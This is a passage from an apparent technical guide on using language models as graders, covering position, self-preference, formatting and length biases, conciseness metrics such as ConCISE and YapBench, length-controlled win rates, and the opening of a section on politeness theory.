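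They also report a counterexample, in which GPT-4 could solve an equation but could not reliably pick the better solution. Neither of their reasons applies well here. "Better" is an overall judgement rather than a single property, and the grader has to follow every step or work out the answer itself to tell a sound solution from a merely plausible one.

The prompt in *PopAlign* tells GPT-4 to write its own answer first, then compare both responses with it and correct their mistakes. This should help with an equation that the model can solve, but grading then takes at least as much work as writing an answer, and a grader whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct response.

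More recent graders still score lower on mathematics than on some simpler properties. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list results from 2025 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, for graders including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These graders scored 69% to 81% on whether a response reached the correct solution to a mathematics problem, and 78% to 97% on whether a response addressed the request. They scored only 36% to 58% on whether a response followed its instructions precisely, although that question can sound simple. These results don't settle whether checking is easier than writing, because they don't show how often the same models would have solved the problems or followed the instructions themselves.

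A test on chemistry exams comes closer to the conditions that Ribeiro and Lundberg describe. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether students' answers met each of 27 yes-or-no criteria, one at a time. It agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions. When they gave it five graded examples, agreement rose to 80.7%. In earlier work on the same exams, a small classifier trained on the human graders' decisions had reached 86.8%.

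The small classifier surely knew less chemistry than Gemini, so its lead probably came from learning how strict the graders were. The argument leaves out this difficulty of matching someone else's standard. A writer can choose an answer that anyone would accept, but a grader has to judge whatever it receives, including borderline cases. A model may therefore write polite emails and still disagree with its users about which slightly curt ones should pass.

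Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one depends on the question the grader is asked as well as on the model. A grader asked which solution to 2x + 5 = 11 is better may have to solve the equation again. Checking whether x = 3 satisfies the equation takes one substitution, which code can do.

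## Systematic errors of model graders

A model grader can match people closely on one property and hardly at all on another. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) measured this with JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already labelled. They gave 11 models the original raters' instructions, where these were available, and compared the models' answers with the human labels. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, one of the best graders in the study. The last column shows how well a single human rater matched the combined human ratings.

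| What the graders judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response follows an instruction | Kappa | 0.84 | Not given |
| The same, when the worse response looks attractive | Kappa | 0.58 | Not given |
| Whether a summary agrees with its source | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a chatbot conversation is safe | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Quality of recipes | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
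| Whether a reply fits a phone conversation | Rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Four qualities of chat replies | Rank correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |

No model agreed best with people on every property. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 came closest on verbosity and on whether a sentence was acceptable, while two Mixtral models came closest on coherence and consistency. All the models did poorly at judging how engaging a text was. On safety, models often refused to answer, and the researchers filled the gaps with random labels. Random labels push kappa towards zero, so where kappa was negative, the answers the models did give must have differed from the human labels more than chance would produce.

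Every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, but call this speculative. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date.

Model graders sometimes disagree with people because of errors that a developer can find without human labels. The developer changes something that should not affect the verdict and checks whether the verdict changes, as in a metamorphic test.

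### Order of presentation

A grader that compares two outputs should choose the same one regardless of their order. If swapping them changes the verdict, the grader was wrong in at least one order. Researchers report either the flip rate (the share of pairs whose verdict changes) or the net preference for one position. The net preference can be low even when many verdicts flip, because preferences for opposite positions cancel out. If a grader picks the first output in both orders for 10 pairs out of 100, and the second in both orders for another 10, its flip rate is 20% but its net preference is zero.

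Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on MT-Bench, the set of open-ended chat questions. They measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a gap of 4.5 points, so a newer model is not always better. (The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, which may have affected their results.)

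Flip rates seem to have fallen. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies with rates of 25% to 50%, while the median in their own tests was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one response is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Flips are still common when two outputs are very similar. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 news articles at a fixed length, then used four models as graders. When the graders had to choose a winner, flip rates ranged from 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The layout of the prompt largely determined which position a grader preferred. In seven of eight combinations of grader and layout, the grader preferred the position next to the article.

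This may explain why results for the same model conflict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it gave inconsistent verdicts on 329 pairs of summaries, and in 273 of them it chose the summary shown second both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same in 794 of 908 inconsistent pairs and chose the summary shown first both times in one. Norman and colleagues, however, found that the same model had a net preference of 4.1 points on MT-Bench. A developer therefore has to measure a model's position bias with the prompt and outputs at hand instead of relying on published results.

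The order of two outputs can change a model grader's choice even when the grader can identify the flaw in one of them. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a research design with a copy containing a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes chose the sound design in one order and the flawed design in the other, and in 92.0% of those cases its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw. Zarei and colleagues think that graders fall back on position when they can't tell which output is better, but that doesn't fit these cases.

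The usual remedy for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ, which doubles the number of grading calls. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench by 4.7 percentage points. Combining the swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised it by 7.5 points, and raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5. Part of the gain may come from recording more ties, since the human labels also included ties.

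Zarei and colleagues instead let graders answer "Equal" and had them reflect on separate criteria before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65%. The figure measures only consistency, so a grader that called every pair equal would show no disagreement.

Most property checks grade one output at a time, so they avoid bias from the order in which outputs are compared. Position within the prompt can still matter. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports position effects when models choose from a set of ordered labels, and none of the corrections tested removed them.

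### Preference for the grader's own outputs

A grader may favour its own text. The test is to compare its verdicts with those of people or other models on the same outputs, because high scores alone could mean that its outputs are better. If a model's summaries win 60% of comparisons when it does the grading and 50% when people do, its self-preference is 10 percentage points.

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that found a clear bias in models towards their own outputs. Results from 2026 are less clear. In Zarei and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120b graded a set of summaries, a quarter of which it had written, but overall it did not favour its own more than the other graders did. Soumik had models choose between answers by Gemini and Claude, and the models did not consistently prefer answers from their own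 family.

Bavaresco and colleagues found that models agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text, and took this as a sign of self-preference. This is weak evidence, because the two kinds of text came from different tasks and lower agreement doesn't show that the models scored machine-written text too high.

The usual remedy for self-preference is to use a grader from another developer, but none of these studies isolates how much that helps. Self-preference matters most when a team is choosing between models from different companies. If both versions of an email assistant use the same model, any self-preference should benefit them about equally.

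### Wording and layout

Small edits to a grader's prompt can change its scores. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that separates pupils' ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. They used it to separate the quality of each output from how a particular prompt turns that quality into a score.

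The researchers made three altered copies of each prompt, one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks and one with five synonyms. They then checked two things:

- Each score should mean much the same under every version. For each version, they measured how much the estimated quality varied among outputs with the same score. The standard deviation of this figure across the versions, divided by its mean, had to be 0.10 or less.
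- At least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to come from real differences between outputs, with the rest due to uncertainty in the estimates.

None of the seven models met both thresholds on every criterion. Of the 14 criteria for text, GPT-4o met both thresholds on six, Gemini 2.5 Flash on three and Qwen3-30B on none. All seven models missed the second threshold when they graded whether a chat reply was understandable. The thresholds are conventions, and a grader that misses one can still be useful, but the results show that a prompt that works for one criterion may be unstable for another.

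More detailed instructions often helped. For the naturalness of chat replies, they reduced GPT-4o's variation between prompt versions from 0.28 to 0.10, and adding step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.01. With GPT-4o-mini, adding reasoning to the detailed instructions raised the variation from 0.21 to 0.47. Keeping the wording fixed is simpler and makes scores for two versions of an assistant comparable, but any error caused by that wording remains in both sets of scores.

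The layout of the graded text can also affect its score. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present a RAND tool that alters responses and checks whether a grader still gives the expected score. They used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how often, on average, the four models gave the expected score.

| Change to the response | School essays | Harmful requests | Security misuse |
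|---|---|---|---|
| None, graded repeatedly | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Different spacing or indentation | 35.0% to 52.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 72.5% to 82.5% |
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout do more harm than changes in wording. This is doubtful for the essays, because the graders usually missed the expected score even when nothing had changed (first row). On harmful requests, layout changes did lower the result by 7 to 18 percentage points, but with only about ten responses per test, differences of this size could be due to chance.

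Soumik's evidence on formatting is stronger. He gave graders pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which uses symbols to mark headings, lists and bold text. A fair grader would call each pair a tie. The share of pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred markdown was 76 percentage points higher than the share in which it preferred plain text. The gap was 68 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

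Unless formatting is being graded, code can strip formatting symbols from the text before the grader sees it. This is especially important when a developer compares two assistants and only one uses bullet points.

### Different verdicts on repeated runs

A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 it nearly always chooses the most likely word, so repeated verdicts should match. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) had 12 models make 534 yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a response was harmful, five times with each of three prompts. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every combination of model and prompt. According to earlier work that Norman and colleagues cite, agreement can drop to 70% at temperature 1.

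A low temperature therefore removes most of this variation, but it doesn't make the verdicts correct. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, yet its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average human score. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 92.3% and 0.340. The nine human raters agreed almost perfectly, so an unclear standard can't explain the low correlations. Llama's scores were too high by 23 points on average.

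Those graders are small and old, and they graded the even weaker GPT-2, but a more recent model has the same problem. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias and also the highest agreement between runs, at 0.992. The two can occur together, since a grader that always picks the first response is perfectly consistent.

Having a model grader check its own work doesn't help much. Biskupski and Kleber showed each of six models its own first verdict and explanation and asked it to correct any mistakes. Results got worse for nearly every combination of model and prompt, though only slightly for GPT-4o.

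### One quality colouring the score for another

A grader may lower the score for one property because of a fault in another, as Hosking and colleagues' human raters did. Hu, Gao and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) by damaging one quality of a text at a time. They had GPT-4 make 18 kinds of change to 1,000 good texts, such as a summary of a conversation about buying a tablet. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each change should affect. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell on four criteria, each scored from 1 to 5.

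| Change | Grammar | Coherence | Agreement with the source | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| A sentence removed | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

GPT-3.5 distinguished the criteria to some extent, since spelling mistakes mainly lowered the grammar score. But a false statement in correct English also lowered a text's grammar score by 2.78 points. GPT-4 detected the intended faults better, but those faults also had more effect on its scores for other criteria.

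The last row matters most for a shortened email. Removing a whole sentence hardly changed the informativeness score, which should have fallen. A grader that behaves like this would pass an email that left out the meeting date, as long as the rest read well.

Hu and colleagues found that clearer instructions barely helped. Longer definitions of the criteria gave almost the same results as short ones, and the pattern remained even when the criterion was left blank. Telling the model to consider only the stated criterion improved results slightly but not reliably. Listing the relevant faults before scoring generally had no significant effect.

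Murugadoss and colleagues varied how much information about the criterion the grader's prompt contained. They used eight datasets with human scores for 34 criteria. The least informative prompt contained only an instruction to rate the quality of the response. Another added the name of the criterion, and the fullest included a definition and a description of each score. They also calculated perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's words are according to a model and requires no grading instructions. Text that resembles what the model would write has low perplexity. The table gives average correlations with the human scores.

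| Model | Perplexity | "Quality" only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Not measured | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

GPT-4 Turbo achieved almost 90% of its best result without being told which property to grade. For Mistral, perplexity alone matched human scores better than any prompt did. Averaged over the models, perplexity had a correlation of 0.430 with human fluency scores, while all three prompts were close to 0.31.

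These figures suggest that graders rely heavily on a general sense of quality, but they don't prove it. People's scores for different qualities tend to rise and fall together, so a grader could match them fairly well by giving the same overall score for every quality. Hu and colleagues' test is more direct because it changes a single quality. Stating the criterion also made more difference when the criterion was unusual. On a set of creative stories with criteria such as whether events made sense, the correlation rose from 0.193 with the vaguest prompt to 0.273 with the criterion's name and 0.340 with the full rubric.

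The most likely explanation is that a grader forms a general impression and then adjusts it for the stated criterion, adjusting more when the criterion differs from ordinary good writing. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer graders may separate criteria better. A developer can test this by having a grader check two emails for important information. The first keeps every fact but has several typos, and should pass. The second is well written but omits the meeting date, and should fail. If the grader gets either wrong, a narrower question such as "Does the email give the date of the meeting?" will probably work better than a longer definition of "important information".

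### Panels of graders

Another common remedy is to have several graders vote. As with human raters, this works well only if their mistakes are independent.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly a model's errors correlated across repeated runs. On LLMBar, a set of response pairs in which the worse response often looks attractive, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71 for four MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. Under the statistical model they used, the majority of three graders with a 20% error rate would be wrong on 19.5% of outputs if their errors had a correlation of 0.7, compared with 10.4% if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.7, using three graders instead of one would therefore triple the cost and remove one error in forty.

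The measured gains were just as small. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent. Yang and colleagues point out that the panel members still shared a prompt, so they may all misread an ambiguous criterion in the same way. Similar training data could have the same effect.

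Dev and colleagues found no gain from using a panel of models to look for rule violations in records of AI agents. The best panel of three was right 90.6% of the time, the same as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone.

Debate between graders can improve on their first-round verdicts without beating the stronger grader alone. When Yang and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model debate with the much stronger GLM-5.1, the final verdicts were right 89.7% of the time, 24 points more than in the first round. GLM-5.1 alone was right on 90.0% of the pairs. Some of the increase may not come from the debate, because the program substituted a default verdict when it couldn't read an answer and didn't record how often this happened.

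Before paying for a panel of model graders, a developer can have each candidate grade the same labelled outputs and count how often the candidates are wrong about the same ones. Two graders with different weaknesses are more useful than five that fail on the same outputs.

### Changing the grader

Replacing the grader can change an assistant's score even if the assistant stays the same. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of four sizes and four successive MiniMax releases as graders. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also clearly improved results on a set of human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. No other step in either family brought a gain that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

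The best grader also depends on the task. Of the 21 models Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at matching human preferences on MT-Bench but 20th at recognising correct answers on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on all three of MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Scores on MT-Bench were close, so ranks there can change easily, but on JudgeBench Opus had a kappa of 0.875 and Llama 0.283.

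More accurate graders tend to have less position bias. On LLMBar, the flip rate was 32.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. However, M2.7, the newest MiniMax release, had the highest rate in its family, so a developer needs to repeat the swap test after every upgrade.

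## Grading conciseness

A word count can't show whether a text is concise, because a text with no unnecessary words can be short or long. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) calls an answer concise if removing any of its words would harm its meaning or accuracy. "The meeting is on Tuesday, which is the day after Monday" has only 11 words, but the last six are unnecessary.

What counts as harm depends on the question and the reader. Someone who asks what time a meeting starts doesn't need the room number, but a new colleague who asks how to get there does. Ghafari and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia point out that a disclosure in a financial answer may look redundant but still be essential.

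A check for conciseness should look for shorter wording as well as words to delete. No word can be deleted from "due to the fact that" without breaking the phrase, but "because" means the same thing. A concise answer can still leave out half of what the reader asked for, so a shortened email needs a separate check for lost information.

### Testing how far an answer shrinks

ConCISE turns the definition into a score:

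1. A model reads the question and the answer and writes three shorter versions: a summary in new words, a selection of the most relevant sentences, and a copy without the unnecessary words.
2. In a second request, a model decides whether each version keeps the meaning and every named entity, such as a date or a place.
3. A program divides the length of each version by the length of the original and averages the results.

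If the model cuts a 100-word answer to 60, 70 and 80 words, the score is:

(0.60 + 0.70 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.70

A score of 1 means that the model could not shorten the answer at all.

The paper's wording doesn't match its formula. For the first summary, the formula has the term 1 − (|A| − |AS|) / |A|, where |A| is the length of the answer. This gives the ratio above if |AS| is the length of the summary. But the text defines |AS| as the difference in length between the answer and the summary. With that definition, the example's differences of 40, 30 and 20 words would give a score of 0.30, and wordier answers would score higher. ConCISE's scores rose with people's ratings of conciseness, so the formula almost certainly uses the summaries' lengths.

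The formula also doesn't use the verdicts from step 2. If a summary drops a date, it gets shorter and makes the original look wordy. A developer who uses this method should discard any version that fails the check.

Ghafari and colleagues tested ConCISE on answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o wrote a padded version of each answer, with the same facts plus repetition and filler. Three people rated the answers from 1 to 5 for conciseness and chose the more concise of two answers.

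| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| ConCISE with GPT-4o | 0.63 | 90% |
| ConCISE with Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.54 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Mistral Large 2 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Asking a model directly | −0.11 | 39% |

The comparison is less fair than it looks because the prompt for the direct score left out the question, which ConCISE and the human raters both had. The prompt for choosing between two answers included the question, but the model still did worse than chance. A bias towards longer text could explain that result, but so could a fault in the set-up, since the padding should have been easy to spot.

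A bigger problem is that Ghafari and colleagues did not compare ConCISE with a word count. They told GPT-4o to make the padded answers "notably longer", so a program that always picked the shorter answer might also have agreed with people more than 90% of the time. The results therefore don't show that ConCISE detects anything a word count would miss. A harder test would compare a long answer that has no filler with a short one that repeats itself.

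### Counting characters beyond a sufficient answer

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, object that ConCISE compares an answer with shorter versions of itself instead of with what the question requires. When they asked for the largest planet in the solar system, Gemini 3 Pro named Jupiter and added its diameter, its mass and how many Earths would fit inside. ConCISE could rate this answer as concise because it can't be shortened much without losing information, even though one word would have been enough.

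Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts for which a short reply is best: 60 unclear messages such as "..." or "42", 126 factual questions and 118 requests for one line of code. For each prompt, they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. The score is the number of extra characters:

excess = max(0, length of the reply − length of the minimal answer)

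The minimal answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so its excess is 12. YapBench takes the median excess for each of three kinds of prompt and averages the medians. The table shows some of the results for 76 models, a few of which appear twice, with and without reasoning.

| Model | Average | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One line of code |
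|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1st) | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 (9th) | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (11th) | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 (14th) | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (30th) | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| GLM-4.5 (76th) | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

Results varied widely between kinds of prompt, which the average doesn't show. GPT-5 had the lowest excess on factual questions but wrote hundreds of extra characters in reply to unclear messages, where it only needed to ask what the user meant.

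YapBench uses a kind of reference answer, but only for its length, so a reply isn't penalized for different wording. This works when everyone agrees on the shortest good reply, and Borisov and colleagues rewrote or removed prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. Still, the paper gives the minimal answer for the freezing point of water in Celsius as "0°C" in one place and "0" in another. That difference hardly matters, but two careful people shortening the same email could easily differ by a sentence.

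The benchmark also doesn't check whether replies are correct. If a model answers "Rome" when asked for the capital of France, its excess is zero, because "Rome" is shorter than "Paris". Borisov and colleagues argue that almost any model can answer these questions correctly. That is plausible for capitals but less so for unclear messages. For example, a model that replies "OK" to "help" gets a perfect score, even though the reply is useless.

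GPT-3.5 Turbo's first place therefore shows that this 2023 model adds little padding to its replies to simple requests. It doesn't show that the model could shorten an email without losing the date. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts that call for detail, which would reveal models that are brief whatever the request. Developers can already avoid the problem by counting characters only in replies that pass a correctness check.

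An email has no agreed minimum, so a developer could apply the definition of conciseness directly. One grader picks a passage that could be cut, code deletes it, and a second grader checks whether the remaining text has lost anything important. If it hasn't, the email fails.

### Length bias in people and models

Length bias is a grader's tendency to score longer outputs higher when the extra length adds nothing. People have it too, though it seems to have limits. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, people and model graders both tended to choose the longer of two answers, people slightly more often. The tendency weakened when the answers differed by more than 100 words. *Cheems* (2025), which covers Chinese, found that people and GPT graders favoured longer answers when the difference in length was moderate, but people preferred the shorter answer when the difference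 was very large. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers people chose were only slightly longer on average, and length alone had little influence.

Some differences are much larger. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked and scored answers to medical questions. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher and scored 0.59 points more on the rubric, after adjustment for the question, the grader, the model that wrote the answer and its position. In simulated six-turn conversations, the difference was three places.

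These figures don't prove bias, because a longer medical answer may be better. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also longer 99.3% of the time, so it was impossible to tell whether raters were responding to length or to the intended improvement. Twelve of the raters later judged pairs in which the weaker output was longer, but this didn't settle the question either, since the added text could contain useful analysis. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) provides somewhat stronger evidence of bias. It reports that the preferred clinical answers were longer but often no better on the qualities that matter for safety.

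A more direct test is to pad an answer without adding information. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that padding can also change an answer's style and fluency, so a grader may be reacting to those rather than to the length.

### Removing the effect of length from a score

The best-known correction is for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the grader prefers the tested model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a prompt could easily change it. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

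Their correction uses logistic regression, the method behind the simple politeness classifier described earlier. It predicts the grader's choice from a sum of three terms:

s = model + length + instruction

- The model term reflects how good the tested model is compared with the baseline.
- The length term is a weight, fitted for each model, multiplied by tanh(*d*), where *d* is the difference in length between the two answers divided by its standard deviation. The function tanh flattens out, so a further 500 words matter less when an answer is already much longer.
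- The instruction term allows for some requests being harder than others for the baseline.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. The result estimates what the grader would have chosen if both answers had been equally long.

Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 for one request, the length weight is 1, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76, which makes *s* 0.36 and the model's probability of winning 59%. Without the length term, *s* is −0.4 and the probability is 40%, so the model is favored only because its answer is longer.

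With the correction, GPT-4's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The ranking of 38 models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The length correction created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% without the correction to 25.9% with it. Limiting the weight given to length reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

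Developers still use this kind of correction. Arena-Hard-v2, a more recent benchmark, has one built in, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses it to compare ways of training a model to write shorter answers.

### Whether longer answers win because they say more

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that graders mostly reward information, and that longer answers tend to contain more of it. It divides an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer.

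One test compared GPT-4's answers with longer and shorter ones. Repeating each answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated versions lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers to a prompt for full detail beat the originals, and the originals beat concise answers. The result for repeated answers is only weak evidence that a grader resists padding, because a grader can reject obvious repetition and still reward subtler padding.

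Their comparison with human choices challenges the correction more strongly. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers under three instructions beat its ordinary answers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | GPT-4 as grader | GPT-4 as grader, with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

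In every row, the correction moved the score further from what people chose. People disliked the concise answers even more than the grader did.

Hu, Song and colleagues conclude that correcting for length after grading is unreliable. They propose comparing each answer with a reference of similar length, chosen from five that range from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words. With these references, the grader's win rates were within about one percentage point of those from people.

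Both findings can be true because they concern different questions. The correction estimates how two models would compare if they wrote equally long answers, which is useful for choosing between models. In the table, the instructions changed the length of the answers, so removing the effect of length also removes much of what people were reacting to. A developer deciding how long an assistant's answers should be needs the uncorrected human choices, preferably from people who use the assistant. Someone who reads fifty emails a day may value detail less than a rater who compares two answers.

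More information doesn't always make an answer better. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), models grading answers about images tended to favour the more informative answer even when it was wrong. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but only slightly above chance when that share rose to 50%. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference should be independent of length, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it. But if the user has asked for a short reply, extra information is a fault even when it is correct.

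### Length bias in recent graders

Some newer graders penalise padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave graders pairs of equally correct answers, one clearer than the other, and padded one answer in each pair. The last sentence of one padded answer begins "Thus, it can be firmly concluded". GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalised it. Padding the clearer answer changed the verdicts of all five clearly more often than repeating the same prompt did.

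Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias because the prompt told graders to ignore length. But filler may have made the originally clearer answer less clear than the other, so some of the changed verdicts could be right. A grader checking for conciseness should penalize padding.

Models from 2025 and earlier differ more. Soumik tested five of them on 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one about 2.8 times as long as the other. For each model, he took the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer and subtracted the share in which it chose the shorter one. The difference was 44 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer, with differences of −4 and −12. When the shorter answer was incomplete because he had cut it off, all five models, including these two, chose the complete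 one at least 88% of the time.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 models on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011 for every model. This is surprisingly low, because chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02 with the benchmark's 2,391 pairs, and because longer answers are sometimes better. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their single grading prompt.

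Summaries gave a very different result. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer of two news summaries won 74% of the comparisons in which the grader chose a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then made every summary about a tenth as long as its article. Only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the requested word count, so a program counted the words and sent each draft back until it fitted. This worked for all but 4 of the 800 summaries.

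With lengths equalised, the longer summary won 57% of the time. The summaries then differed by about one word on average, which can hardly have influenced a grader by itself, so the remaining preference probably reflects content. Equalising lengths is a good way to compare two summarisers, but it can't show which is better at deciding how much to write.

None of these corrections can fix a single pass-or-fail verdict, because the regression adjusts an average over hundreds of comparisons and matching lengths only helps when a grader compares outputs. A developer who checks properties one output at a time can instead test the grader by padding a few dozen good outputs with filler and grading them again. The padded outputs should still pass on politeness and on keeping the important information, but fail on conciseness.

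## Grading politeness

A program can measure an email's length by counting its words, but no count can show whether the email is polite, because politeness depends on how the recipient takes it, and two recipients can take the same email differently.

### Politeness as protecting face

Most research on politeness starts from the theory in *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987). It explains polite speech through face, meaning a person's public self-image. People want others to like and approve of them, and also to leave them free to act. Requests, criticism and refusals threaten these wishes, and speakers use politeness to limit the damage. The table illustrates the theory's four strategies with a refusal of next week's meeting.

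| Strategy | Name in the theory | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Bald on record | "No, I can't meet next week." |
| Friendly | Positive politeness | "I always enjoy our talks, but I can't meet next week." |
| Deferential | Negative politeness | "I'm so sorry to be difficult, but I'm afraid I won't be able to meet next week." |
| Indirect | Off record | "Next week is completely full." |

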